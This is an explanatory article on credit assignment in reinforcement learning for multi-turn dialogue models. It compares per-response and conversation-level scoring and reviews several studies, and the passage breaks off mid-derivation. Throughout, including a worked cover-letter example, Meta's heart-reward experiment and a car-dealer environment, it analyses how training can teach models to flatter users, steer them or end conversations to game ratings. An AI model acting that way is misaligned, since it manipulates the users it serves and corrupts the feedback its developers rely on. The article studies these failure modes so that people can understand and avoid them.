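# Turn-Level and Conversation-Level Credit Assignment in Training Dialogue Models

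## How a conversation becomes a reinforcement learning problem

A dialogue model is a language model that answers a user's messages one after another. Developers usually train it first to imitate text and then by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives numerical scores for them and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that scored well. A dialogue model's actions are its replies, and the scores come from people, from a second model trained to predict people's judgements, or from an automatic check on the result.

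Replies in a conversation are hard to score because they affect what happens later. A clarifying question looks unhelpful until the user answers it. A compliment may put the user in a good mood and raise every later rating. Credit assignment is the rule that determines how much a given score raises or lowers the credit for each earlier reply. In per-response training, a developer scores each reply on its own and treats the conversation so far as a fixed prompt. Another scheme scores each turn, meaning a user message and the model's response to it, and also counts later scores toward it. A third gives the finished conversation a single score.

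Training that passes later scores back to earlier replies can teach a model to plan ahead for the user's benefit. It can also teach the model to manipulate the user through flattery, steering, or prolonging the conversation. Whether scoring each turn prevents this depends more on how far back later scores are passed, and on what the grader had seen or predicted when it gave the score, than on whether the score is attached to a turn or to the whole conversation.

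### Policy, reward and return

The policy is the model seen as a rule. Given the history hₜ, meaning everything said in the conversation before the response at turn t, it assigns a probability π(aₜ | hₜ) to each response aₜ that the model might give. The reward rₜ is the score that turn t receives. The return Gₜ adds up the rewards from turn t onward, possibly with less weight on the later ones:

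Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The turn discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much rewards from later turns count. They count in full when γ is 1 and not at all when it is 0. When γ is 0.5, a reward three turns away counts for an eighth of its value.

A Q-function predicts the return that follows from giving a certain response after a certain history. Its average over all the responses the policy might give is the value of that history, V. A baseline is a number to compare a response against, often an estimate of V, and the advantage is how much better the response did than the baseline. Training multiplies each response's update by its advantage, so responses that beat the baseline become more likely and worse ones become less likely. Lambert (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that subtracting a baseline makes the updates much less noisy, and leaves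 their average unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the response.

Two algorithms recur in this literature. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, whose predictions of the return serve as the baseline. It also limits how much one batch of data can change the probability of what the model wrote. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores to get that response's advantage.

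### Tokens, turns and whole conversations

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, so it is not obvious what should count as a single action. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software environment for training language-model agents, describes three options. If each token is an action, an episode has thousands of steps, and each token has to be assigned a value. Successful projects that take this approach tend to give one score at the end and apply no discount. If each response is an action, each step is one turn. If the whole interaction is one action, there is only one step, however many messages it contains. This makes GRPO easy to apply, but it fixes the discount factor at 1 and rules out separate scores for separate turns.

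A conversation is made up of turns, and turns are made up of tokens, so a training method has to assign credit at more than one level. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, splits the problem into identifying which turn mattered and which tokens within it mattered. Giving every action the same score becomes a bigger problem as the interaction gets longer. Zhang notes that in a long agent run, one wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

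Moving between tokens and turns is mathematically simple in one respect, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The logarithm of that probability is a sum, and so is its gradient (the direction in which to change the model's weights to make the response more likely). Reinforcing a response therefore means applying the same multiplier to all its tokens. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a conversation therefore has the same return whether it is described in tokens or in turns, given the same rewards, the same stopping rule and no discount.

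The "no discount" condition matters because a per-token discount can nearly erase rewards from later turns. With a discount of 0.99 per token, a 500-token reply shrinks the next turn's reward to less than one percent of its value. The discount looks mild, but it gives almost no weight to anything beyond the current reply. A per-turn discount does not depend on reply length.

Some evidence also suggests that the turn is a natural unit. Ren and colleagues looked at a critic's predictions across 2,048 trajectories from one training run of a search agent. Differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variation within a trajectory, and the predictions changed comparatively little while the model was writing. This result comes from a single run on web search rather than chat, but Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, give a reason to expect something similar elsewhere.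 Each step within a response adds one token that the model chose, whereas a whole block of outside text arrives at once between responses. They argue that a token-level critic, which has to fit both kinds of step, ends up averaging over them and predicting both less well.

### One step or many

The simplest setting for reinforcement learning with language is the contextual bandit, in which the learner sees a situation, picks an action, and gets a reward, and the action has no effect on the next situation. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind the first ChatGPT, works this way. The training program draws a prompt from a dataset, the model writes one completion, a reward model scores it, and the episode ends. Lambert stresses that the completion does not define the next prompt. Even when the prompt is a long chat, the training program treats it as a single situation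 that calls for a single action.

Lambert reports that virtually all such implementations set the discount to 1. This discount applies across the tokens of one completion, so the start of a reply shares in the score as fully as the end. It does not give full weight to future turns. Nothing follows the completion, so the discount across turns is in effect 0.

The many-step alternative is the Markov decision process, in which an action earns a reward and also helps determine the next state, the situation in which the learner must act again. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) models dialogue this way. The state is the conversation so far, the action is the model's response, and the next state is the conversation with that response and the user's reply added. Ordinary single-turn training is the special case with a horizon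 of one step. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) likewise contrasts a "degenerate" process that stops after one response with an agentic process, whose objective is a discounted sum of rewards over many steps.

A state is Markov if it contains everything about the past that affects the future. A transcript isn't, because it leaves out the user's mood, what the user already knows, and whether the user believed the last reply. Zhang therefore treats multi-turn interaction as a partially observable process, in which the model sees only part of the state. The hidden part is the interesting one for the question of influence, since a flattered user and an unimpressed one can type the same "thanks".

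### The policy gradient over turns

What does the training program actually compute? It looks for the change in the model's weights that would raise the expected return, which is the policy gradient. The derivation starts from the probability of an entire conversation: the probability of the opening message, times that of each response given its history, times that of each user message given the text before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Only the response terms contain the model's weights, because the user's next message, given the text so far, does not depend on them. So the other terms have a gradient of zero and drop out, and what remains is one term per response with a multiplier attached. In the form that Liu and colleagues use for turns, the gradient is the average, over sampled conversations, of

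Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) × [ Σ(k ≥ t) γᵏ⁻ᵗ rₖ ]

The term in brackets is the return Gₜ, and practitioners subtract a baseline from it. It excludes rewards from before turn t because a response cannot change scores the grader has already given. Including them would add noise to the gradient estimate without changing its average.

No gradient passes through the user, and the training program neither has nor needs a model of how a compliment at turn 1 raises the rating at turn 2. The higher rating is included in the return for turn 1, which gives the compliment a larger weight in the update. After enough conversations, compliments become more common. A model can learn to influence people this way even if nobody intended it and the algorithm has no explicit term for influence.

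Myopic training sets γ to 0, which leaves only the k = t term and reduces the bracket to rₜ. Training then makes each response more or less likely based only on its own immediate score, so the turn-2 rating no longer directly affects the probability of the turn-1 compliment.

The exact gradient of a discounted sum that starts at the first turn multiplies the term for turn t by an additional factor γᵗ, counting the first turn as 0. Liu and colleagues' formula, like most code, omits this factor. As a result, setting γ = 0 trains every response in the conversation on its own score, which is what people mean by myopic training. If the factor were included, γ = 0 would train only the opening response.

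### Answer, ask or flatter

In a hypothetical two-turn conversation, a user pastes in a cover letter and wants to know whether it is good enough to send. The model can open with one of three replies.

The model can ANSWER at once with general advice, which the user rates 0.7. But because it doesn't know which job the letter is for, its follow-up misses the point and gets 0.3. It can instead ASK what the job is. The user rates this question only 0.4, since it gives them nothing to use yet, but rates the tailored edit that follows 0.9. The model can also FLATTER the user by praising the letter warmly and adding one small tip. The user rates that reply 0.6 and, charmed by the praise, rates the second reply 0.9, although a careful grader would give the second reply 0.2.

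Lang and colleagues observe that people usually want a direct answer from a chatbot, but that asking for details may be better when the chatbot lacks the information to respond well. They note that a rater can hardly tell whether answering or asking is right without seeing how the user reacts and what the chatbot does next. FLATTER adds a response that improves the later rating without improving the later help.

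The table gives the return of each opening, the first rating plus γ times the second.

| Opening | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | γ = 0 | γ = 1/6 | γ = 1/2 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANSWER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1.0 |
| ASK | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 1.3 |
| FLATTER | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.05 | 1.5 |

Myopic training selects ANSWER. FLATTER ties with ANSWER at γ = 1/6 and scores highest at every larger γ. ASK scores higher than ANSWER once γ exceeds 1/2, but never higher than FLATTER, which has the same second rating and a first rating 0.2 higher. Giving later ratings more weight therefore removes the bias against clarifying questions, but it introduces flattery first.

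Training on the full return can encourage clarifying questions at first and discourage them later. Suppose the model starts by choosing each opening a third of the time, and the baseline is the average return, about 1.27. ASK then has an advantage of +0.03 and FLATTER one of +0.23, so both become more common at ANSWER's expense. As FLATTER spreads, the baseline climbs towards 1.5. Once it passes 1.3, ASK's advantage turns negative and training starts to remove the clarifying questions. A developer who checked the model partway through might see more questions and wrongly conclude that training was working as intended.

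If the second rating is instead accurate, FLATTER gets 0.6 and then 0.2. Its return is then lower than ANSWER's at every γ. At γ = 0 the correction does not affect the opening's return, which excludes the second rating. In this example, ASK is the best opening if and only if the second rating is accurate and γ is above 1/2.

### Four choices that often pass for one

People who describe a training scheme as "turn-level" or "conversation-level" often conflate four separate decisions: which part of the conversation receives the score, how far back later scores are credited to earlier turns, what the grader has seen or predicted, and which model wrote the conversation histories.

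Whether a score is attached to a turn or to the whole conversation matters less than the labels "turn-level" and "conversation-level" suggest. If a grader reads both turns of the cover-letter conversation and gives one score equal to the sum of the two ratings, FLATTER gets 1.5, ASK 1.3 and ANSWER 1.0, the same as with separate scores and γ = 1. The average update is also the same. Only the noise differs, because the second response's multiplier now includes a first-turn rating that the response could not affect. A score on a single turn can also depend on what happens in later turns. *TAMTRL* (2026) describes a method for training models to work through long texts in stages while keeping a running memory. Each turn gets its own reward, based on a teacher model's probability score for that turn, which is then multiplied by 1 if the final answer is right and by 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm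 treats the turns as independent samples, but no turn earns a reward unless the final answer is right, so setting γ to 0 would not make the training myopic in any useful sense.

The discount, or whatever rule replaces it, determines how far back later scores count toward earlier turns. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey, contrasts methods that give the full sequence one advantage with a variant of GRPO that credits an early turn for its own result, such as the quality of a search, plus a portion of the final outcome. This variant scores individual turns while keeping a horizon that extends to the end of the sequence.

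The turn discount γ can determine which strategy a model learns, even when the task stays the same. Liu and colleagues varied γ while training a small Qwen3 model to guess a number between 1 and 50 with "higher" or "lower" as feedback. Smaller values produced games with fewer turns, approaching the roughly 5.6 guesses needed when halving the range each time. With γ fixed at 1, a slow win is worth as much as a quick one, and Liu and colleagues point out that earlier projects using GRPO had to tune the maximum number of turns to get efficient play. This evidence comes from a toy game with a clear right answer.

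A rater who sees only the history and the response must guess how useful a clarifying question will be. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* instead simulates the turns that follow and labels the response by their outcome.

In the paper (2024), annotators reply to each candidate question according to what they meant by their query, read the resulting final output, and only then state whether they prefer asking or answering directly. Ties go to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions. The preference applies to the first response but already reflects the next turn. Such a grader has seen the 0.9 edit that follows ASK, so ASK can beat ANSWER even at γ = 0. If the grader is the charmed user, FLATTER also gets credit for its 0.9. ASK can also win if an overseer predicts its later usefulness without observing the outcome.

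The history before each response can come from a log of old chats, or from the model in training as it talks to people or to a simulated user, which is a language model playing the user. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction for evaluation: in static tests the transcript is fixed in advance, while in interactive ones the next user message depends on what the model has just written. The same distinction applies to training. With fixed histories, the model's response at turn 1 can't change the prompt it gets at turn 2. But if the model generates its own histories and has learned to flatter, the users it meets at turn 2 will already be pleased by the flattery, and it will learn from their ratings there, even if γ is 0 and those ratings aren't credited to the opening response.

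Logs that supply the responses as well as the histories bring a further difficulty, because the choice of response may have depended on something the text leaves out. In a customer-service archive, for example, staff may have asked questions only of callers who sounded patient, and the transcript does not record patience. Zhang proves that in such cases the text, the action and the outcome together may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. The proof constructs two worlds that produce identical logs, although the action raises the expected reward by a half in one and lowers it by a half in the other. A model that samples its own responses avoids this problem because its choice, given the history, is random and cannot depend on anything about the user that is missing from the text.

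## Scoring each response on its own

Most methods for training on human preferences treat a chat as a set of separate one-turn problems, according to *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024). This is practical because a developer with an existing pipeline for single prompts can use it for conversations with almost no changes.

### Cutting a conversation into prompts

The first step, which Lambert calls unrolling, turns a chat with four user messages and four model responses into four training examples. The first example contains the opening message and the first response. The second contains everything through the second response, and so on. Each example ends with the response it is meant to train.

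The training program then masks everything before that response. Masked text stays in the input, so the model can use it as context, but it doesn't count toward the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The model therefore doesn't learn to write the user's messages, and in that example it doesn't learn from its own earlier replies either. Lambert describes unrolling for the imitation stage. Some developers instead mask only the user's messages at that stage and train on all the model's replies at once.

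According to Gao and colleagues, preference training usually treats all but the last turn as one long prompt and optimizes only the final reply, so a four-turn chat gives one example instead of four. They report that the inventors of direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model, prepared a well-known set of Anthropic chats this way.

Next comes a comparison. A labeller sees a history h with two responses, a and a′, and picks the better one. A reward model r learns to predict these choices. In the standard version, the probability that a beats a′ is

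P(a beats a′ | h) = σ( r(h, a) − r(h, a′) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and training adjusts r to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. The dialogue model then trains on the reward model's scores, with stored histories as its prompts.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both leaves the probability unchanged, as Lambert points out. Since both responses follow the same history, any effect of that history on the labeller's mood cancels out. If a user is already delighted, both scores rise, and the comparison reflects only which reply was better from that point.

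### Who labels, and where the chat goes next

The labellers may be paid annotators working from written guidelines, which *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes as the traditional arrangement. They may also be the product's users, who may or may not click a reaction.

Whether the conversation continues from the chosen response depends on how the developer collects the data. If an annotator compares two replies during a live chat, the chat has to continue from one of them, most naturally the preferred one. If the conversation histories come from a log, the next user message answers the reply the user originally saw, even if a labeller later prefers a different one. If a user reacts to a single reply, the conversation can only continue from that reply.

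If the labeller judges the first reply before the second turn exists, none of these arrangements gives that reply credit for the second turn. They still affect which conversation histories appear later in the dataset. If every chat continues from the better reply, the model gets little practice at recovering from a bad one.

### Why the horizon is one turn

Scoring a response on nothing but its history and its own text amounts to setting γ to 0. Two replies with the same score get the same push, even if one of them ruins the rest of the conversation. In the cover-letter example, this favours ANSWER. (Immediate ratings can also favour flattery directly, which is a separate problem.)

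An annotator can still reward a response they expect to help later. If they expect a much better edit to follow the clarifying question and score it 0.8 instead of 0.4, ASK wins. How much this helps depends on how accurately the annotator predicts the later turns.

### Histories from another model

Fixed histories also cause what Gao and colleagues call covariate shift, the statistical term for a mismatch between the inputs a model trains on and the inputs it receives in use. The earlier turns in the training set come from another model, often an older version of the one being trained, while in deployment they come from the trained model itself. As a result, the trained model may do very well at continuing another model's conversations but badly at continuing its own.

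A made-up case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model gives a bad reply 5% of the time when the history resembles its training data, but after its first bad reply the history is so unlike that data that every later reply is bad too. Based on the training error alone, we would expect 0.5 bad replies in a ten-turn conversation, but the actual expected number is about 2.4. Real models can recover, so this is close to a worst case, but a low error on the training set doesn't measure how well they recover.

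Gao and colleagues connect this mismatch to two failures that other researchers had observed: models don't ask for missing information, and they can't correct their own mistakes in mathematics. The connection is plausible for mathematics, since a model that has only seen someone else's competent work has not been trained to repair its own. The one-turn horizon could instead explain why models don't ask for missing information, because better histories would not raise the score of a clarifying question that the rater dislikes.

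REFUEL, an algorithm proposed as a remedy, makes two changes. It trains on conversations that the current model has written, and it also counts what happens later in each one. A developer can make the first change without the second.

### What the model's own histories add

If the developer keeps γ at 0 and collects fresh histories after every update by having the current model talk to simulated users, the covariate shift mostly goes away, but a reply still gets no credit for putting the user in a good mood.

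Changing the model changes the average immediate score by changing both how the model responds to a given history and which histories occur. The full gradient of that average has a term for each effect. Training with γ = 0 keeps only the term for responses. Collecting new histories keeps the data up to date, but the update still leaves out the model's effect on which histories occur.

In the cover-letter chat, suppose the model has opened with FLATTER and the charmed user will rate any second reply 0.9. GRPO samples several second replies to that history. They all score 0.9, which is also their average, so every advantage is zero. If the program instead used one baseline for all histories, second replies in charmed chats would get larger multipliers, but the effect of the extra amount would average to zero across the possible replies, and none of it would be credited to the opening.

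Conversation histories that a model writes itself can still greatly affect its performance. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) trains a model on math problems that a simulated user reveals piece by piece. The model first imitates example chats in which the assistant holds off answering, or asks for missing information, until it has the whole problem. It then writes its own replies in new conversations, and training pulls its final answer toward the one the original model would give if it received the whole problem in a single message. Its earlier replies get no gradient.

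Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, solved 44.7% of the problems before training and 55.6% after the first stage. Adding the second stage with stock replies in the earlier turns raised this to 60.0%. When the model wrote those earlier replies itself, it reached 71.7%. The method imitates a target and uses no reward, but the last two results differ only in where the earlier replies came from, and that change added nearly 12 points without passing any credit from later turns to earlier ones.

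### Lost in conversation

The best-known evidence of weak multi-turn performance comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025). The paper took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks in six areas, including Python programming, database queries, arithmetic and summarizing, and split each one into pieces called shards. In one problem, Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to make 60. In the sharded version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the build rate, the target and the melt rate in later messages.

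GPT-4o-mini plays the user and reveals at most one shard per turn, choosing whichever fits the chat so far, so a model that asks about the melting usually gets that shard. The model can attempt an answer at any turn. The conversation ends when an answer is right or the shards run out.

The experiment has two single-turn comparisons. One gives the model the original instruction, and the other gives it all the shards as a bulleted list, to test whether rewording alone lowers scores. Rewording had very little effect, with scores on the bulleted list averaging 95.1% of scores on the original across 15 models. When the same shards arrived over several turns, scores fell by an average of 39% relative to the original. GPT-4.1 dropped from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries and from 91.7 to 70.7 on arithmetic.

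Much of the loss was in consistency. Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times per model and setting. A model's good runs, measured at the 90th percentile, got only 16% worse, but the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled. So the models could often do the task when it was given in pieces, but whether they succeeded on a given try was close to random.

Models have trouble when a new message changes what the whole answer should be. In a translation test where the user supplied a German document two sentences at a time, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did no worse than when they received the whole document at once. Each pair of sentences can be translated more or less on its own.

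It is less clear how far this carries over to real chats. Few people give out information so sparingly, although in a smaller test on complex instructions, two pieces were enough to cause a large drop. In other respects the set-up favours the model. The simulated user always supplies everything in the end, and Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) note in the conference version of the paper that a model gets credit for its best attempt across all turns, while it has only one attempt in the single-turn setting.

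Newer models still show the drop. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found that the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python, some models lost only 10 to 20%. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran four of the tasks with the shards in a more logical order, in case the original shuffling had lowered the scores. GPT-5.2, since superseded, still averaged 48.5, against about 91 with the full instruction. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, fell from 94.7 to 60.8.

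### Does per-response training cause the drop?

Laban and colleagues found that the models answer before they have enough information, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then keep relying on their earlier answers when the missing details arrive. One would expect this if raters had rewarded an immediate answer over a question. But the study tested finished models from eight families and did not train the same model with and without credit for later turns, so it does not show whether per-response scoring caused this behaviour. The example chats that the models imitated first may have been just as important.

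Other researchers are more definite. Chen and colleagues blame training that optimizes the immediate next-turn reward, though they cite earlier work for this and don't test it. Liu and colleagues agree that answering early is a sensible response to training that rewards helpfulness and often penalizes evasion. But they argue that the root cause is a mismatch between what a user means and how a model reads it, and that better training alone can't fix this because the missing information isn't in the text. In support, they show that GPT-5.2's score rises from 48.5 to 72.6 when a second model rewrites the chat as one complete request.

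The rewriting result is useful, but the argument about missing information doesn't fit this benchmark, because the shards together contain everything in the original instruction and the model has them all by the last turn. Training also fixed most of the problem on math, where Chen and colleagues' method closed 75% to 100% of the gap across five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

That result also weakens the case for blaming the short horizon itself. The models' training never passed a later score back to an earlier reply. They learned to wait and ask because the example chats showed an assistant doing so, and the people who designed those examples knew that more information was coming. Training with a one-turn horizon can therefore produce good clarifying questions if whoever writes the examples or gives the scores values them. The evidence is limited to small models and a cooperative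 simulated user, mostly on school arithmetic.

Models do not always rush to answer. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applies the sharding design to questions that require looking up documents. When retrieval was on and the search query drew on the chat history, the assistants attempted an answer in 44.2% of their turns and asked for clarification in 40.7%.

### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

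Meta has trained on per-response feedback from real users. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can give a reply a heart, called a Love reaction, and Han and colleagues built a reward model to predict which replies would get one. Each of its million training examples consists of up to ten turns of history, the latest user message, the reply, and whether the reply got a heart. Only about 0.1% of replies get one, so the team raised the share of replies with hearts in the training data to 10%.

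They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on three scores, for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. For each prompt the model wrote four replies, and training reinforced the one that scored best. Three versions all used weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and differed only in the weight on hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the middle version got 9.7% more hearts than the version with no weight on hearts. The strongest got 28% more, which raised the share of replies with a heart from 0.1% to 0.128%. The models became more cheerful, but by the helpfulness model's scores, helpfulness fell 4% in the middle version and 16% in the strongest.

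They also said goodbye more often, with the share of replies containing "bye" rising from 0.72% to 2.0% in the middle version and 2.8% in the strongest. The strongest sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. The questions Han and colleagues counted were closing offers such as "How can I help you further?", so the drop is not direct evidence about clarifying questions, but it does show that the reward discouraged replies that invite another turn.

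Counting later hearts would have given Meta's system some incentive to keep people talking. Without that incentive, it learned to end conversations, so a method that ignores later turns had a large effect on them. Longer-term engagement influenced only the choice of signal. Meta chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, but no reply got credit when a user came back.

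The goodbyes probably come from how people use the button. Han and colleagues found that users tend to give a heart as a closing note, and that replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. Someone who puts a heart on a farewell may well be thanking the model for the useful replies before it, but per-response training gives all the credit to the farewell.

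## Scoring the whole conversation

A developer can also give the finished conversation one score and apply it to every reply. In Meta's case, this would have credited the useful answers before a farewell, along with anything else the model did during the conversation to bring about a high score.

A conversation-level reward R arrives after the last turn, T, and every earlier turn gets a reward of zero. When γ is 1, the return is the same from every turn:

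G₁ = G₂ = … = G_T = R

The first reply gets as much credit for the result as the last, so the optimization horizon extends to the end of the conversation, however long it is.

Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, argue for scoring the whole conversation using the example of a model that sells things. Someone rating only the opening message may see too high a price as a mistake, but it can be the first step of a plan that ends in a better sale. A rater can tell whether the plan worked only after the conversation ends. The example also shows the risk of a longer horizon, because the plan works by changing what the customer is willing to pay.

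Comparing finished conversations can also let the user's mood bias the result. When the grader compares single responses to the same history, the mood created by that history cancels out, but finished conversations share only their starting point. If the model flattered the user in one conversation and the user's later messages are warmer as a result, that conversation may look better to the grader.

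### Preferences between finished conversations

Shani and colleagues turned conversation-level comparison into an algorithm with a convergence proof. The model holds two conversations from the same starting context, and a judge picks the better one. P(x ≻ x′) is the probability that the judge prefers the finished conversation x to x′. Each conversation's final state contains the full transcript, so the judge can consider every turn.

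Averaging over conversations gives P(π ≻ π′), the probability that a conversation by policy π beats one by policy π′. The goal is a policy that no rival beats more than half the time:

π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by switching strategy. The more usual approach fits a score to each conversation, which assumes that the judge's preferences follow a single ranking. If a judge prefers conversation A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can match those preferences. There is still an unbeaten policy, because a policy can choose among the three at random.

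Training also penalizes the model for moving away from a reference policy μ, typically the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty has strength α and uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Shani and colleagues prove that the divergence between two policies over whole conversations equals the expected sum of their divergences at each turn, so training can apply the penalty turn by turn.

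They then define a Q-function based on preferences. For a response a after history h, it is

Q(h, a) = E[ P(x_end ≻ π′) − α × (KL divergences from μ, summed from this turn on) | h, a ]

Suppose a teaching model at turn 3 can either lecture or ask what the student already knows. The Q-value of asking is the probability that the resulting lesson, continued by the current model, beats a lesson by the rival policy π′, minus the penalty. The rival's lesson starts from the beginning, so the two lessons may differ from the first message onward.

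The algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), uses the current model as its own rival. In training round n it changes the probability of each response according to

πₙ₊₁(a | h) ∝ μ(a | h)^(αη) × πₙ(a | h)^(1−αη) × exp(η Qₙ(h, a))

where η is the step size. The first two factors form a weighted average of the reference model and the current one, and the third raises responses that tend to lead to winning conversations. If two responses are equally likely under both models and have Q-values of 0.6 and 0.4, then with η = 1 the better one becomes about 1.22 times as likely as the other. The program updates each turn separately, yet every update depends on how the conversation ends.

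The convergence result bounds the KL divergence between the equilibrium policy and the latest policy by a constant divided by n + 1, so doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the bound. The guarantee covers the latest policy, which is more useful than a guarantee about the average of all policies so far. However, the constant can grow with the cube of the number of turns, and the proof assumes a tabular setting, in which the program stores separate probabilities for every possible history and knows the Q-values exactly.

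No language model meets those conditions. The version for neural networks uses a critic to estimate one value per turn and leaves out the term that keeps each new policy close to the previous one. Shani and colleagues also tested two methods related to MTPO. MTPO-τ computes the Q-values with a blend of the current and reference models instead of the current model alone. Conversation-level RLHF replaces the preference inside the Q-function with a reward model's score for the finished conversation.

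### A teacher and a car dealer

To test these methods, Shani and colleagues built an environment called Education Dialogue. Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, wrote conversations of roughly 10 to 15 turns in which a teacher explains a topic such as photosynthesis or the French Revolution. Each student prefers to learn in a particular way, such as through hands-on activities or stories, and may become rude, anxious or disengaged if the teacher does something else. The teacher doesn't know this preference in advance. The team fine-tuned one small T5 model (an older Google language model) on the teacher's lines and another on the student's, then trained the teacher model by reinforcement learning in conversation with the student model.

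They compared the conversation-level methods with two baselines that score single turns. Both baselines start with two possible teacher replies at each turn. In the first, Gemini reads the conversation so far and picks the reply it expects to lead to the better interaction. In the second, the teacher and student models continue the lesson to the end from each reply, and Gemini compares the two finished lessons.

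Gemini Ultra also judged the final comparisons, on 1,000 conversations per pairing. The table shows how often it preferred the first method to the second. Per-response RLHF is the baseline in which Gemini predicts the better reply.

| Comparison | 770M-parameter models | 3B-parameter models |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation-level RLHF over per-response RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO-τ over per-response RLHF | 72.3% | 95.1% |
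| MTPO-τ over conversation-level RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

The 3B results are striking, but conversation-level RLHF had only a small lead with the smaller models. The baseline that the conversation-level methods beat also took some account of later turns, since its grader was a model that had to predict how the lesson would go.

The baseline with played-out lessons is a closer test of the horizon because its grader is shown how each lesson ends. It appears only in a separate set of comparisons with a smaller judge, Flan-T5 XL. There, conversation-level RLHF won 59.2% of the time against the played-out baseline and 60.1% against the forecasting one. The played-out baseline won 48.5% of the time against the forecasting one, so showing the grader the outcome brought no gain in this experiment. Shani and colleagues suggest that labels from played-out lessons become outdated because they describe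 how an earlier version of the teacher would have continued the lesson.

The judge's instructions list clear and enthusiastic teaching, active participation and a student who feels comfortable, and describe these as "key elements other than whether the student was able to understand the topic". Nobody tested what the student had learned, so a teacher could score well by keeping the student cheerful, even if it taught little.

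The second environment, Car Dealer, explicitly rewards influencing the customer. A T5 dealer tries to sell a car to a simulated customer, and its reward is the sale price, which another model reads from the transcript. The reward doesn't account for whether the customer got a good deal. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the price reached an average reward of 58.4. MTPO, which received only preferences between pairs of conversations, came close at 57.1. When MTPO and conversation-level RLHF both used models fitted to preference data, MTPO reached 58.6 and RLHF reached 53.2.

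Shani and colleagues acknowledge that these 2024 experiments are a proof of concept. The models were small even then, no person took part in the conversations, and in Education Dialogue, Gemini both supplied the training preferences and judged the results. The 95% figure therefore measures how well the teacher learned to produce conversations that Gemini prefers. *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* (2025) extends the theory with two further algorithms and reports improvements over several preference-training baselines on multi-turn conversations with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. A model again judged which conversation was better.

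### One advantage for every turn

MTPO uses a critic to estimate how much each turn mattered. GRPO has no critic, so applying it to whole conversations gives one advantage per conversation. In *STEP* (2025), for example, the group consists of several attempts at the same task, and each attempt's final reward replaces the score for a single response.

*PBSD* (2026) writes out the gradient for conversation-level scoring turn by turn, with the same advantage multiplying the term for every token of every reply. This is still current practice. The method in *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) can use separate scores for separate turns, but when a dialogue has only one score, it copies that score to every turn.

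If the three cover-letter conversations form one group, the baseline is again about 1.27. Each advantage in the table is the conversation's return minus this baseline. The table omits the division by the standard deviation, which would rescale all three advantages equally.

| Opening | Return | Advantage for both replies | Careful grader's score for the second reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANSWER | 1.0 | −0.27 | 0.3 |
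| ASK | 1.3 | +0.03 | 0.9 |
| FLATTER | 1.5 | +0.23 | 0.2 |

The worst second reply gets the strongest reinforcement, seven times as much as the tailored edit that follows the clarifying question.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, show where such errors come from. At any turn, they split the shared advantage into three parts:

R − E[R] = [V(h) − E[R]] + [Q(h, a) − V(h)] + [R − Q(h, a)]

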